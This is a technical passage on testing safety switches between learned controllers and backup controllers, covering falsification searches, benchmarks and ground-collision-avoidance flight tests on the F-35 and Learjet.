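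The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. With SAC, the override was never needed in standard conditions. With PPO, the network either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the override. In another test on a pendulum, the researchers fixed the interval at a long value and let the network learn only the command. The override then acted on 80.6% of the steps, so the backup did most of the balancing.

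Handovers that are rare in standard conditions may become frequent when the plant changes. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, the best controller triggered the override on 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the plant's mass by 30% without retraining the controller, the figure rose to 13.9%, though the system stayed stable. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity with little loss of normal performance.

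## Searching for switching failures by simulation

Switching defects often appear only under certain combinations of conditions, such as high speed, a slow brake and a badly timed command. Engineers look for these combinations with falsification, which runs many simulations to find inputs that make the system violate a stated requirement. Each run gets a score for how close it came to a violation, and the scores guide the choice of the next inputs.

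### Setting up the search

The search varies the plant's starting state, its surroundings, sensor errors, delays and the learned controller's commands, all of which the monitor and backup must handle. Engineers keep the monitor, backup, claimed region, decision period and return rule fixed because these are under test.

For a 10-second run of the example car, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the search could choose the car's starting speed and gap, an error in the measured gap, the brake delay, the time when the pedestrian walks away, and one acceleration command for each second. These fifteen numbers describe the whole run.

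The meaning of a failure depends on whether the simulated values are within the range the designers assumed. If they allowed for up to 0.2 s of brake delay, a failure at 0.15 s shows that the design does not handle conditions it was meant to handle. A failure at 0.4 s shows only that the design depends on the assumption, and engineers then have to find out whether real brakes are ever that slow.

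Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "always, from 0 to 10 s, the gap is greater than zero". *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn such a statement into a number called its robustness. Suppose a quantity must always stay below 1.0, and a run records values of 0.5 and then 1.2. Subtracting each value from the limit gives 0.5 and −0.2. "Always" takes the smallest of these differences, so the robustness is −0.2, and a negative value means a violation. "Eventually" takes the largest difference, and "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values. The search tries to make the robustness as low as possible.

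### A score for each defect

For "no collision", the robustness is the smallest gap during the run. It is a poor guide to switching defects, as the four runs below show. In three of them, a car whose designers assumed 6 m/s² of braking approaches the pedestrian at 20 m/s. The fourth follows the chattering drone from the previous section, which hovers around 100 m while its two controllers alternate.

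| Run | Closest distance | Margin at handover | Closest distance after restarting the backup | Most switches in 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound switch | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 1 |
| Late switch | 12 m | −3.3 m | −3.3 m | 1 |
| Weak backup | 12 m | 0.7 m | −3.0 m | 1 |
| Chattering drone | 99.7 m | 99.7 m | 99.7 m | 10 |

In the late run, the brakes take effect at 30 m, too late to stop, but the pedestrian walks away when the car is 12 m off. In the weak-backup run, the brakes take effect in time, at 34 m, but slow the car at only 5.4 m/s², and the pedestrian again walks away at 12 m. The car comes closest to the pedestrian in the run where everything worked, so that run looks the most dangerous by this measure. A search that minimises the closest distance would therefore move away from all three defects.

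A search for late switches should instead minimise the lowest recovery margin at any handover:

J_late = min over all handovers k of m(t_k),

where m is the margin to the edge of the claimed region and t_k is the moment when the backup's first command takes effect. The margin has to come from the simulator's true state. If it came from the monitor's own estimate, a sensor error would hide the late switch that it caused. If the monitor never switches, the search can use the lowest margin in the whole run, so that a missed switch also counts.

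To test for a weak backup, the simulator saves the complete state at each handover, then restarts from it with the backup in control for the whole run and the pedestrian stationary. The score is the car's closest distance to the pedestrian in this second run. If the car would overshoot, the score is the overshoot distance as a negative number. The saved state has to include the brake pressure and any running totals in the controllers, because otherwise the backup would start from a cleaner state than in a real handover.

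The chattering score is the number of switches allowed in any one second minus the largest number that occurred in one second. With a limit of two, the drone's ten switches in one second give a score of −8. An average over the whole run would be less sensitive, since ten switches in a 100-second run average only 0.1 per second.

Engineers can use the margin and the restart together to tell a late switch from a weak backup. If the margin is positive and the restarted backup fails, the claimed region is too large. If the margin is negative and the restarted backup fails, the switch was late and the backup may also be weak, which engineers can check by restarting it from the last moment when the margin was positive. If the margin is negative but the restart succeeds, the switch violated the designers' rule, but from a state the backup could handle.

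Engineers could join the three requirements with "and" and search once, but computing the robustness would then mean comparing metres with switches per second. Shi and colleagues note that such a search also tends to violate the easiest requirement repeatedly and overlook the rest. Their tool, Synthify, works on one requirement at a time, usually the most promising and occasionally a random one. On eight control systems run by neural networks, it found violations of more than twice as many individual requirements as PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool.

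Synthify also saves time by replacing each network with a faster imitation built from linear controllers, and it found a single violation 12.8 times as fast. None of the eight systems tested had a backup controller. In a Simplex system, a handover can depend on one exact command, so engineers would have to reproduce every failure with the real network.

### One complete search

The procedure below searches for late switches using simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. It follows Shi and colleagues' version.

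1. Set a range for every input and a budget, such as 1,500 simulations.
2. Draw a random set of inputs. If the starting state lies outside the recoverable region, draw again, because no switch could save the plant from there.
3. Run the simulation. Record the true state and the controller in charge at every step, and save the complete state at every handover.
4. Compute the lowest margin at handover. If it is negative, go to step 7.
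5. Change the inputs slightly, then simulate and score the new run in the same way. If the new score is lower, keep the new inputs. If it is higher by Δ, keep them with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.
6. Repeat step 5 a fixed number of times, then start again from step 2. Stop when the budget runs out.
7. Repeat any failure with a shorter simulation time step, to rule out a numerical error. Then restart the backup from the saved state to see whether it could still have recovered.
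8. Return each input to its normal value in turn, and leave it there if the failure persists. The inputs that still differ from normal are the ones that cause the failure.

The search has a 61% chance of keeping a candidate whose margin is 0.5 m larger when T is 1 m, but less than a 1% chance when T is 0.1 m. Accepting some worse scores helps here because a small change in the inputs can add or remove a handover and make the score jump, which misleads methods that follow the score's slope.

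A search for chattering needs only a different score in steps 4 and 5. A search for weak backups also needs a restart after each handover, which can double the amount of computation or more.

### Driving the learned controller's side

The commands in the simulation can come from the real learned controller. Any failure then proves that the system as built can fail in the simulator, so such a failure deserves attention first. But a good controller may never trigger the monitor, as happened in the microgrid performance tests of Damare and colleagues. The results also go out of date when developers retrain the controller.

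Random commands test the broader guarantee that the plant stays safe whatever the learned controller does. One failure disproves it if the commands stayed within the permitted range. But random commands largely cancel out. If the simulation draws a new acceleration for the car between −3 and 3 m/s² every 0.1 s, the car's speed typically changes by only 1.2 m/s in 5 s, compared with 15 m/s under full acceleration. Holding each command for 1 s raises the typical change to 3.9 m/s.

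A worst-case search chooses whichever commands lower the score, as in the procedure above. A failure disproves the same promise, usually after fewer runs. It doesn't prove that the real controller would ever issue those commands, but it still matters because a retrained network might. To judge how urgent the repair is, engineers can start the real controller a few seconds before the failure and see whether it causes the same failure.

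Fault injection is a compromise in which the real controller drives and the simulator briefly corrupts its commands, much as Jäger and colleagues reversed their robot's steering for 3 seconds. A failure proves that the switch cannot handle that particular fault.

### Deriving hard tests from a game

A search can waste much of its simulation time on crashes that no controller could have prevented, such as when a slow car cuts in right in front of a fast one. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) looks for failures that a better controller would have avoided. It treats driving as a game in which the controller tries to stay safe and the environment tries to force a violation.

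A small example shows how the game works. A quantity x must stay between −10 and 10. At each step it doubles, the controller adds a push u of at most 3 in either direction, and the environment adds a disturbance d of at most 1:

x(next) = 2x + u + d.

From x = 2, a full push of −3 against the worst disturbance keeps x at 2. From anywhere above 2, the environment can drive x upward whatever the controller does. It can force x past the limit of 10 in one step from above 6, in two from above 4 and in three from above 3, and these thresholds approach 2 as the number of steps grows. The controller can therefore keep x within the limits from any start from −2 to 2, and the hardest starts are at the two ends.

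A controller that pushes back with u = −x, up to its limit of 3, looks sound when it starts from 2 with no disturbance, because x stays at 2 forever. With a disturbance of 1, it pushes with only −2 and x rises to 3. From there no controller can save the system, and x goes through 4, 6 and 10 to 18. The calculation supplied both the difficult start and the disturbance that the test needed to reveal this failure.

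Chou and colleagues did the same for two driving tasks, cruise control behind another car and lane keeping. They sampled starting states on the edge of the controller's winning set. If the tested controller let the car leave that set, the environment could play its winning strategy. Where it had no winning strategy, the environment used a rule of thumb to push the car towards the limits.

The cruise control tests covered nine simple controllers, made up of three designs with three tunings each. For one tuning of each design, the table gives the share of runs starting at the edge of the winning set that ended in a crash.

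| Controller | Lead car holds its speed | Lead car plays the game | Lead car brakes as hard as allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, low gain | 14% | 64% | 100% |
| Proportional-integral, low gain | 15% | 55% | 72% |
| Predictive, 8-step horizon | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Plain hard braking caused more crashes than the game strategy for all nine controllers. One likely reason, which Chou and colleagues mention in another comparison, is that their method picks any winning disturbance rather than the most aggressive one.

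Lane keeping gave the opposite result. With the original code of Comma AI, an open-source driving package, the simulated car left its lane in every run when the game chose the road's curves, in about 27% of runs when a simpler rule chose them, and in at most 1.4% on a straight road. Engineers therefore have good reason to try both a game and a few obvious bad scenarios. Chou and colleagues used a simplified car model and warn that these figures may not reflect the software's performance on a real car.

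Starting at the edge of the winning set did not always produce more failures. When the lead car slowed down, starts well inside the set often led to as many violations or more, because the car behind had time to speed up before it met the problem. Edge starts were usually better at exposing failures in the first moments of a run, and a persistent disturbance was better at exposing those that build up slowly.

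The winning set also helps to show which failures were avoidable. Chou and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo, a general falsification tool, 100 times on Comma AI's cruise control. It found a violation in 68 runs, but 17 of these started outside the winning set, so the violation may have been unavoidable.

These searches tested controllers without a switch. Chou and colleagues also used the winning set to supervise Comma AI and override its unsafe commands, but they show only example runs. To adapt the method to a Simplex system, engineers would replace the winning set with the backup's recoverable region, which is usually smaller. They would also assign the learned controller's commands to the environment's side until the handover. The method needs a model simple enough that the sets can be computed, which rules out many plants.

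### Mapping a boundary when simulations are slow

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera, and a simple controller steers. Each simulated run takes about 3 minutes, so 1,500 runs one after another would take about 75 hours.

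Their tool, SYSAI, reduces the number of simulations needed by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome for untried inputs, and SYSAI next simulates the input expected to reveal most about the boundary between safe and unsafe. In one analysis, it mapped the starting offsets and headings from which the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. The runtime monitor can then check whether the aircraft's starting offset and heading fall inside a simple shape, such as an ellipse, fitted to that region.

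SYSAI also found conditions in which the network fails more often. The developers had trained it only on images from 9 a.m., and its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann derived a rule that permits operation between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The last half hour falls within the period of the reported drop, so it would be sensible to test it further.

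One network performed very well overall but failed when dirt on the camera lens covered certain parts of the image. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it detects dirt in a critical area, and to a trusted fallback if neither network is adequate.

To prevent chattering, the monitor limits how often control may pass between any two components. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, He and Schumann allow a switch to the second network only if the image has been poor for 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for 20. Such a rule adds a delay, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s travels 50 m in 10 seconds, so a search for late switches should include cases in which the image deteriorates just before a turn or near the runway's edge. The published results cover centreline tracking but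 not how well the switch works, and He and Schumann leave harmful switching transients to future work.

### Measuring the switch itself

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a software framework for comparing monitors by recording the same quantities for each. It runs a chosen monitor in a simulated scenario and reports the time per decision, the distance from unsafe states, the time to collision, each controller's share of the run and the number of switches. It also stores the run, so that engineers can inspect the state at any moment.

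Time to collision is calculated as if nothing changes course, and it is a poor guide to whether the backup can still recover. The example car, travelling at 30 m/s and 60 m from an obstacle, has 2 seconds left but needs 75 m to stop. At 10 m/s and 10 m away, it has 1 second left but can stop in 8.3 m. None of the standard metrics gives the margin at handover, though engineers could calculate it from the stored run and restart the backup from the state at handover.

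In simulated car-following and flight scenarios, Miller and colleagues compared a monitor that predicts a single path with one that computes reachable sets. With three aircraft, the single-path monitor averaged 11.8 ms per decision and the reachable-set monitor 58.8 ms. With ten, the averages were 49.8 ms and 114.1 ms. The simulation advanced in 50 ms steps, so the reachable-set monitor would have fallen behind in real time in both cases. The comparison covers only computing time, so it cannot show whether the single-path monitor switches late more often.

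### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, whereas a worst-case search may return one that requires a very improbable sequence of disturbances. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to examine ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The search chooses disturbances step by step, using reinforcement learning or a related tree search. It receives a reward for reaching a failure, such as a near mid-air collision, and is penalized for each improbable disturbance. If a run ends without a failure, the penalty grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

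Suppose the car's distance sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A single error of 3 m might cause a late switch, and so might three errors of 1 m in a row. Under a normal distribution, the penalty is 18 for the single error and 6 for the three smaller ones (2 each). The three small errors are therefore about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely, and adaptive stress testing would score them higher. This result depends on the assumed error distribution, and if the real sensor sometimes fails outright, a single large error could be the more likely cause.

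In the original application, the failure was a near collision between aircraft whose pilots followed the system's advice. For a Simplex system, engineers could instead define the failure as a negative margin at handover between the two controllers and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

### The F-16 benchmark and the ARCH competitions

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides a public benchmark that closely resembles a Simplex system. The benchmark is a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables and a simplified ground-collision recovery. After a short delay, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and returns control to the pilot. The code is unrelated to the software on real F-16s.

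The main requirement is that the aircraft stays above the ground. Some test cases also shift the centre of gravity by up to 25% or change the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55%, because these vary with the payload. Heidlauf and colleagues also pose the challenge of finding the edge of the backup's recoverable region, the set of states from which the recovery succeeds. A monitor could use this boundary to decide when to start the recovery.

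The yearly ARCH-COMP competition uses a version of this model to compare falsification tools. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. For the F-16, the tools may vary only the initial roll, pitch and yaw, which put the aircraft in a dive of 63° to 72°. The recovery is already under way, so the task tests how a backup controller performs from difficult starting states. The task includes no learned controller and no decision about when to switch.

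The tools do this task well. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists four sets of F-16 results in its main comparison, all with a crash in every trial, after 1 to 389 simulations on average. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) again lists four sets with a crash in every trial, after 46 to 389 simulations on average. The competition's checking software does not yet support this model, so the organisers did not confirm the crashes independently.

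No tool is best at every task. The 2026 entrants included GLLMPro, which asks the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. One task was to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. When the inputs had to follow a fixed format, random sampling failed in all ten trials, while GLLMPro succeeded on its first simulation in every trial. Full throttle is an obvious guess, and GPT-5 may have seen this car model in its training data, since the model has long been public. A subtler task was to exceed a lower speed while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm. GLLMPro succeeded in eight of ten trials, and random sampling succeeded in all ten.

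The competition also includes neural-network controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, but no model in either year pairs a learned controller with a backup and a switch. The results show that current tools can find rare violations in complex simulations, but not how well they find late switches or chattering.

### What a search without failures establishes

Failing to find a violation can be weak evidence that a controller is safe, as the steam condenser results show. In 2025 the tool FReaK found a violation in all ten trials of the less restricted version of the task, after 45 simulations on average, and the organisers confirmed the violations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no other tool found a violation.

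A statistical guarantee did not prevent this error. Part-X, one of the algorithms in the competition, estimates what share of possible inputs cause a violation and gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. For both the steam condenser and the F-16, it found no violation and reported an upper limit of zero. It reported the same limit for a requirement on a line of five cars, even though it had found violations in nine of its ten trials. Part-X fits a statistical model to the inputs it has tried, and such a model can miss a small failure region between them.

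If 1,500 independent random runs produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of runs drawn in the same way would fail. They can't make this calculation for a guided search, because each run depends on earlier ones. Even with random sampling, 1,500 runs have a 22% chance of missing a defect that affects 0.1% of the inputs, and the learned controller may steer the plant into exactly those inputs. The 0.2% bound also applies only to the simulator, and a monitor that passes there can still fail on the real plant, as Jäger and colleagues found with their robot.

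When a search finds no failures, engineers can test how strong that evidence is by planting a defect and checking whether the search finds it. For the car, they might add 0.1 s to the brake delay or make the claimed region 5% too large. If the search finds the planted defect in all ten trials, they can be 95% confident that it would miss that defect in at most about a quarter of trials. If it finds the defect in only two, then finding no failures in the original system is weak evidence that the system has no defects of that kind.

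## Switching defects found in flight tests

Much of the public flight evidence on switching comes from automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. A human pilot takes the place of the learned controller, and an automatic recovery is the backup controller. While the pilot flies, the switching monitor predicts the path of the recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the recovery when waiting longer would be too late, and the pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear.

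The real F-16's recovery rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, as in the simulated benchmark. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, traces the programme to the 1980s, so the US Air Force spent decades developing and extensively flight-testing the system before fielding it in 2014. By 2018 it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft.

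### A human in the unverified role

*F-35 AGCAS Testing* (Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues, 2019) lists the priorities for such a system in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid the ground. Preventing crashes can reasonably come last because an aircraft is rarely about to hit the ground, so a system that startles pilots or spoils their manoeuvres could do so far more often than it prevents a crash. F-16 researchers warned early on that false alarms might make pilots turn the system off.

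This order pushes designers to trigger the recovery as late as they safely can. They measure lateness by available reaction time, which is how much later the recovery could have started and still cleared the terrain. For the example car, 36 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, the available reaction time is the 2.7 m recovery margin divided by the speed, or 0.13 s. In F-16 flight tests, pilots seldom considered a recovery a nuisance if less than 1.5 s remained.

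Most of the findings about the switch from these tests also apply to learned controllers, because the prediction, the map, the delays and the backup's starting state matter in the same way whether a pilot or a neural network was flying before the switch.

The 1.5 s limit does not apply to learned controllers, because it reflects what pilots tolerate. Switching away from a neural network early reduces performance, but designers may accept that for the extra safety. Pilots also provide a safeguard that learned controllers do not. On the F-35, chevrons appear in the pilot's helmet display 3 s before a recovery, and the pilot can start a recovery manually or cancel one at any time. A Simplex system does not let the learned controller cancel a switch to the backup controller.

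Pilots also rarely put an aircraft on course to hit a mountain, but a flawed neural network might do so on every flight. A switch's good safety record with pilots is therefore weak evidence that it could handle hundreds of activations.

### Early recoveries on the F-35

Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base began flight tests of the F-35 system on 31 October 2018, about seven years ahead of the original plan. They could move quickly because the design closely follows the F-16's. After three days they allowed the system to be used on all development test flights without special monitoring, and they finished testing it on the F-35A, one of the aircraft's three versions, in April 2019.

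Pilots dived towards smooth ground and flew towards rising terrain. To keep the aircraft farther from the ground, the team raised the minimum terrain clearance, a setting that makes the system recover at a greater height. Even at the highest setting, some tests left a safety margin of less than 4 s. Pilots therefore had orders to cancel the automatic recovery and fly their own if the aircraft reached the abort limits, without judging whether the system was working.

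The requirement was an available reaction time of less than 1.5 s. Most recoveries missed it.

| Recoveries | Share within 1.5 s | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.1% | 1.74 s | 5.01 s |
| Dives shallower than 45° | 50.6% | 1.60 s | 4.31 s |
| Dives steeper than 45° | 20.0% | 2.17 s | 5.01 s |
| Dives shallower than 20°, with less than 140° of bank | 53.6% | 1.51 s | 2.67 s |

Recoveries that missed the limit started too early. The monitor always calculated that less than 1.5 s was left, but the aircraft recovered better than the monitor predicted, so more time was actually left. The claimed recoverable region was therefore smaller than the true one. An engineer who checked only the monitor's figures would have concluded that every recovery met the requirement.

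The error can be large in a steep dive. An aircraft diving at 45° and 400 knots descends about 480 ft per second, so a recovery with 5 s to spare would start about 1,700 ft higher than one with 1.5 s to spare.

These results are a problem for the second priority, not interfering, but mostly reassuring for the third, because only one recovery went below the set clearance, and by a very small amount. The requirement itself was also part of the problem. The team knew from earlier programmes that the 1.5 s limit suited only shallow dives, and nobody had applied it to low-speed recoveries, which the F-35's automatic throttle had made possible. Peticolas and colleagues advise test teams to help draft such requirements.

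### A leftover value and a bad map tile

The F-35 tests also exposed software faults largely unrelated to how well the aircraft flies. One was in the pull-through logic, which engineers had added because hard split-S manoeuvres caused nuisance activations on the F-16. In a split-S, the pilot rolls upside down and pulls through half a loop. The pull-through logic reduces the predicted height loss during a recovery, so the monitor can wait longer before activating.

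Part of this logic started from a default load of 1 g on the first recovery, but on later recoveries it started from a load recorded during an earlier manoeuvre. If that load was 4 g, the next recovery would start from 4 g even if the aircraft was flying level at 1 g. Restarting the software before every test run would hide this fault, because it appears only when one recovery follows another. Learned controllers could expose it more often than pilots if they trigger the backup repeatedly.

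Another fault involved the terrain map, which the monitor assembles from tiles. If any tile in the local map was bad, the monitor treated the aircraft as off the map, even when every tile it needed to scan was good. It then reverted to a flat-earth model at 50 ft above ground level, so it could miss a ridge for which it had good data.

Missing terrain data has played a part in a fatal crash. Gahan describes a Norwegian C-130J transport that flew into a mountain in Sweden, killing all five people on board. Its terrain warning system had no data north of 60° latitude, where the aircraft was flying. That system could only warn the crew, but an automatic one would have had the same gap in its data.

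The F-35's internal fault checks were also too sensitive, and reported that the collision avoidance system had failed when it was still working. In one jet, wiring specific to the test set-up added to the problem. Such a false alarm can leave the aircraft without automatic protection, so engineers who tighten fault checks also need to count how often the backup becomes unavailable.

### Have ESCAPE: a predictable switch that hit the terrain

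Transports and bombers cannot pull up at 5 g, and sometimes turning away is safer than climbing. A collision avoidance system for these aircraft therefore needs several escape paths. NASA had flown a small drone with a system that used three escape paths. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) reports tests of the idea on a Learjet, a small business jet standing in for a heavy aircraft.

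The team made six flights in August and September 2015. The Learjet flew at 15,000 ft, more than 5,000 ft above real ground, while software shifted the position given to the monitor so that it calculated as if the aircraft were among mountains in California or Canada. Collisions with this virtual terrain were harmless, so the team could test the switch at and beyond the edge of the recoverable region.

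One version of the system had three paths: a straight climb at 15° and level turns to the left and right at 60° of bank. The monitor projected each path 31 s ahead and marked it blocked if it came within 300 ft of a terrain point. When all three were blocked, the monitor took control and flew the path with the longest predicted time to impact. A 0.5 s margin was meant to cover delays.

The switch was predictable, selecting the same path as in the simulator in 19 of 21 runs. But in the 12 runs for which Trombetta gives a miss distance, the aircraft hit the virtual terrain 11 times and cleared it by 39 ft once. A test that checked only whether the monitor worked as designed would have passed the system despite these collisions.

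One cause was a weak backup, which commanded a fixed sequence of loads calculated for a single flight condition. The Learjet could not hold the 15° climb as it lost speed. Over 17 s at 310 knots, a 12° climb gains about 450 ft less than a 15° one, more than the 300 ft safety distance. The aircraft also took about 0.25 s to respond to commands, which used half the time margin.

The other cause was the choice of path. In one run, the paths became blocked in this order:

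| Path | When the monitor found it blocked | Predicted time to impact at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | At the first check | 22 s |
| Right turn | By the 26th check | 10 s |
| Straight climb | By the 50th check | 17 s |

The monitor waited until every path was blocked, then at the 50th check chose the left turn because it had the longest time to impact. That path had already been blocked for more than 1.5 s, three times the 0.5 s margin. The straight climb was the last path to be blocked, so it was the one the margin was most likely to protect. The climb might have failed too, given how poorly the Learjet held its angle, but the left turn was already predicted to fail when the run began.

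The monitor also stopped checking the terrain once it had chosen a path, so it could not correct a bad choice. When Trombetta restarted the checks during an escape in the simulator, the aircraft changed path and avoided the terrain. Safety rules on software changes prevented the team from trying this in flight.

Trombetta points out that the set-up was partly artificial because the software placed the aircraft deep among mountains, whereas a real flight might have triggered a recovery sooner. This makes the result a less reliable estimate of how often the system would crash, but the faulty selection rule is a design defect wherever the aircraft starts.

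A five-path version, which added climbing turns, did better and chose the expected path in all 43 runs. In the comparison results, it cleared the terrain by 185 to 304 ft at three of five test points and had no clearance at the other two. It never chose a level turn, so Trombetta concluded that three paths would be enough if all three climbed.

### Have MEDUSA: five paths, checked continuously

A follow-up project, Have MEDUSA, made 11 flights with the same kind of Learjet in September 2018. Gahan reports the results. The new system had five escape paths:

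- a straight climb at up to 12°
- climbing turns to the left and right at 30° of bank
- turns to the left and right at 60° of bank.

Up to 12.5 times a second, the monitor projected all five paths 30 s ahead from the aircraft's current speed, height and attitude. It added 200 ft to the terrain map as a safety buffer and took control only when all five paths were blocked.

This trigger fires when every available escape path is blocked, meaning that each path would hit terrain raised by 200 ft. Without that buffer, the switch would come too late, because the aircraft would already be outside the recoverable region. The buffer therefore has to cover every delay and prediction error. It works only vertically, so it gives almost no protection beside a sheer cliff.

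In Gahan's main text, the chosen path is the last one to close, while in the abstract it is the one with the longest time until impact. These rules can select different paths, as the Have ESCAPE run showed. Anyone building on the design would need to find out which rule the software used.

The most important change was that the monitor kept checking all five paths during an escape and could move from one to another. The main differences between the projects were:

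| | Have ESCAPE | Have MEDUSA |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the aircraft | A moving point | Detailed model based on Learjet flight data |
| Starting condition | Straight and level at one speed | Level, climbing, diving or turning |
| Safety margin | 300 ft around the aircraft and 0.5 s | 200 ft added to the terrain |
| Terrain checks during an escape | None | Continuous |
| Wind | Ignored | Included from the fifth flight, but with errors |
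| Return of control | After 31 s | When a path reopened |
| Virtual impacts | 11 of 12 runs with three paths | None at 12.5 checks per second |

The team flew at one virtual mountain from three directions, at two speeds and three real altitudes, for a total of 18 combinations at each checking rate. The aircraft never hit the terrain at 12.5 checks per second, but sometimes did at 6.25 and about 1.6. The monitor also needed to look further ahead when it checked less often. Looking 16 s ahead was enough at the fastest rate, but even 30 s did not prevent impacts at the slowest.

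Some of these impacts probably occurred because less frequent checks meant fewer corrections while the aircraft was flying the escape, so prediction errors had more time to build up. The distance flown between checks probably does not explain all of the impacts. At 270 knots, the aircraft travels 36 ft between checks at the fastest rate, 73 ft at the middle rate and 292 ft at the slowest. Unless the slope is nearly vertical, 73 ft of travel uses up only part of a 200 ft vertical buffer.

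The 18 runs at 12.5 checks per second produced no impacts, which is encouraging, but they all involved the same mountain. Even if they were independent random runs, a true failure rate of up to 15% could have produced the same result. No single change has been shown to cause the improvement over Have ESCAPE, because the team changed the model, the buffer, the paths and the terrain together. Continuous checking is the strongest candidate, based on Trombetta's simulator trial.

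### Large prediction errors

Gahan's team also tested the predictions by triggering each escape path by hand from level flight, turns, climbs and dives, then comparing the flown path with the predicted one for 30 s. The aim was a maximum error below 100 ft, and up to 300 ft was acceptable. None of the 120 tests met the aim, and only three stayed within 300 ft. The maximum errors ranged from 172 ft, in a straight climb from level flight, to 6,568 ft, in a steeply banked left turn that began in a dive.

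The direction of a prediction error matters as much as its size. In 54 tests the aircraft turned more widely and climbed less than predicted, which would take it closer to terrain. In 44 it turned more tightly and climbed more than predicted, and the other 22 were mixed. The errors tended to be worst after dives and varied with speed. At 220 knots the aircraft usually turned more tightly but climbed less than predicted, while at 270 knots it did the reverse, so no single correction to the model would have fixed the errors at both speeds.

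The team had expected better accuracy because the monitor predicted each path with the same control laws that the autopilot used to fly it. This removes one source of error, but the prediction still depends on the model of the aircraft and the air around it. Gahan identifies three likely weaknesses:

- **Wind.** In 88% of the tests, the aircraft drifted from its predicted path in roughly the direction of the wind. The predictions for the first 30 tests ignored wind altogether. For the other 90, a crew member typed in the wind beforehand, but the aircraft still drifted this way in most of them.
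- **Automatic trim.** The Learjet adjusts its horizontal stabiliser during flight to relieve loads on the controls. The prediction assumed that the stabiliser stayed where it was. The team discovered this feature only after flight testing had begun, and could not disable it for safety reasons.
- **Engine thrust.** The model used a simple table of thrust values and did not capture how the engines respond when the throttle moves. The team did not measure how much error this caused.

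The system could still avoid the terrain because the prediction errors started small and grew with time. In one climb, the error reached 754 ft after 30 s but stayed below 300 ft for the first 13 s. An aircraft that clears a ridge in 10 s does not need an accurate prediction for the following 20 s. The system also checks continuously, so it replaces an old prediction before its error becomes large. The errors still matter because the decision to switch depends on the first prediction, and a longer mountain range would give them more time to grow.

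### A result that could mean two things

To test for nuisance activations, the team flew 500 ft above the ground beside real mountains with the monitor running but disconnected from the controls. Paths seldom closed, and when one did, the crew agreed that it should have. Gahan concludes that the system showed no tendency towards nuisance activations.

On three flights, however, the system indicated that a level turn towards the mountains was available when the whole crew thought it was not. A monitor may avoid false alarms only because it is too optimistic. The pilots could have been too cautious, but steep turns at 270 knots were generally wider than predicted, which gives some reason to believe them. The crew of one flight recommended a thorough analysis of these moments. Flying the same turns at altitude against virtual terrain would show whether the crews were right.

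### Faults that the main results leave out

Gahan excludes the first three flights from the data analysis because the team used them to debug the software. The daily flight reports describe the faults, several of which would have made the switch useless.

On the second flight the software froze. After a restart, the monitor did not react to virtual terrain because it had loaded the wrong starting latitude, longitude and altitude. Once the crew corrected these values, recoveries started as expected, but the system did not return control to the pilot for the rest of the flight. The same thing happened on most of the third flight, and the pilot had to disconnect the system to get control back.

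Also on the third flight, the aircraft began a climbing right turn by rolling right and dropping its nose below the horizon, and the pilots had to intervene. While investigating a separate run of safety trips, the crew found a copy-and-paste error in the code that sent an elevator signal to the ailerons. The report does not establish whether this error caused the dive.

Changes between flights also caused problems later. Before the seventh flight, someone changed how the software accepted wind data, and nobody noticed until the software had chosen an unexpected path in three tests. The crew then corrected the wind input and repeated the tests.

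None of these faults would appear in a proof of the switching rule or in a simulation that used a different build of the software. Engineers can look for them with a short test on the aircraft after every software change, in which they trigger each escape, check that the controls move the right way, and confirm that control returns. The Have MEDUSA team ran a ground check before flying and found no major discrepancies, so a ground check is useful but cannot replace repeating the basic cases in the air.

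### When handing back control trips another monitor

Switching back to the pilot was the weakest part of Have MEDUSA. As soon as one escape path reopened, a separate autopilot rolled the wings level and aimed for level flight before the pilot resumed control. At higher speeds, the autopilot pushed the nose down so abruptly that the load fell from 2 g to below 0.25 g. The Learjet's own safety system then disconnected the experimental controls and gave control to a safety pilot. This happened during five hand-backs on each of two flights. The manoeuvre repeatedly made crew members motion sick, and Gahan judges that the aircraft would probably have exceeded its limits without the safety system.

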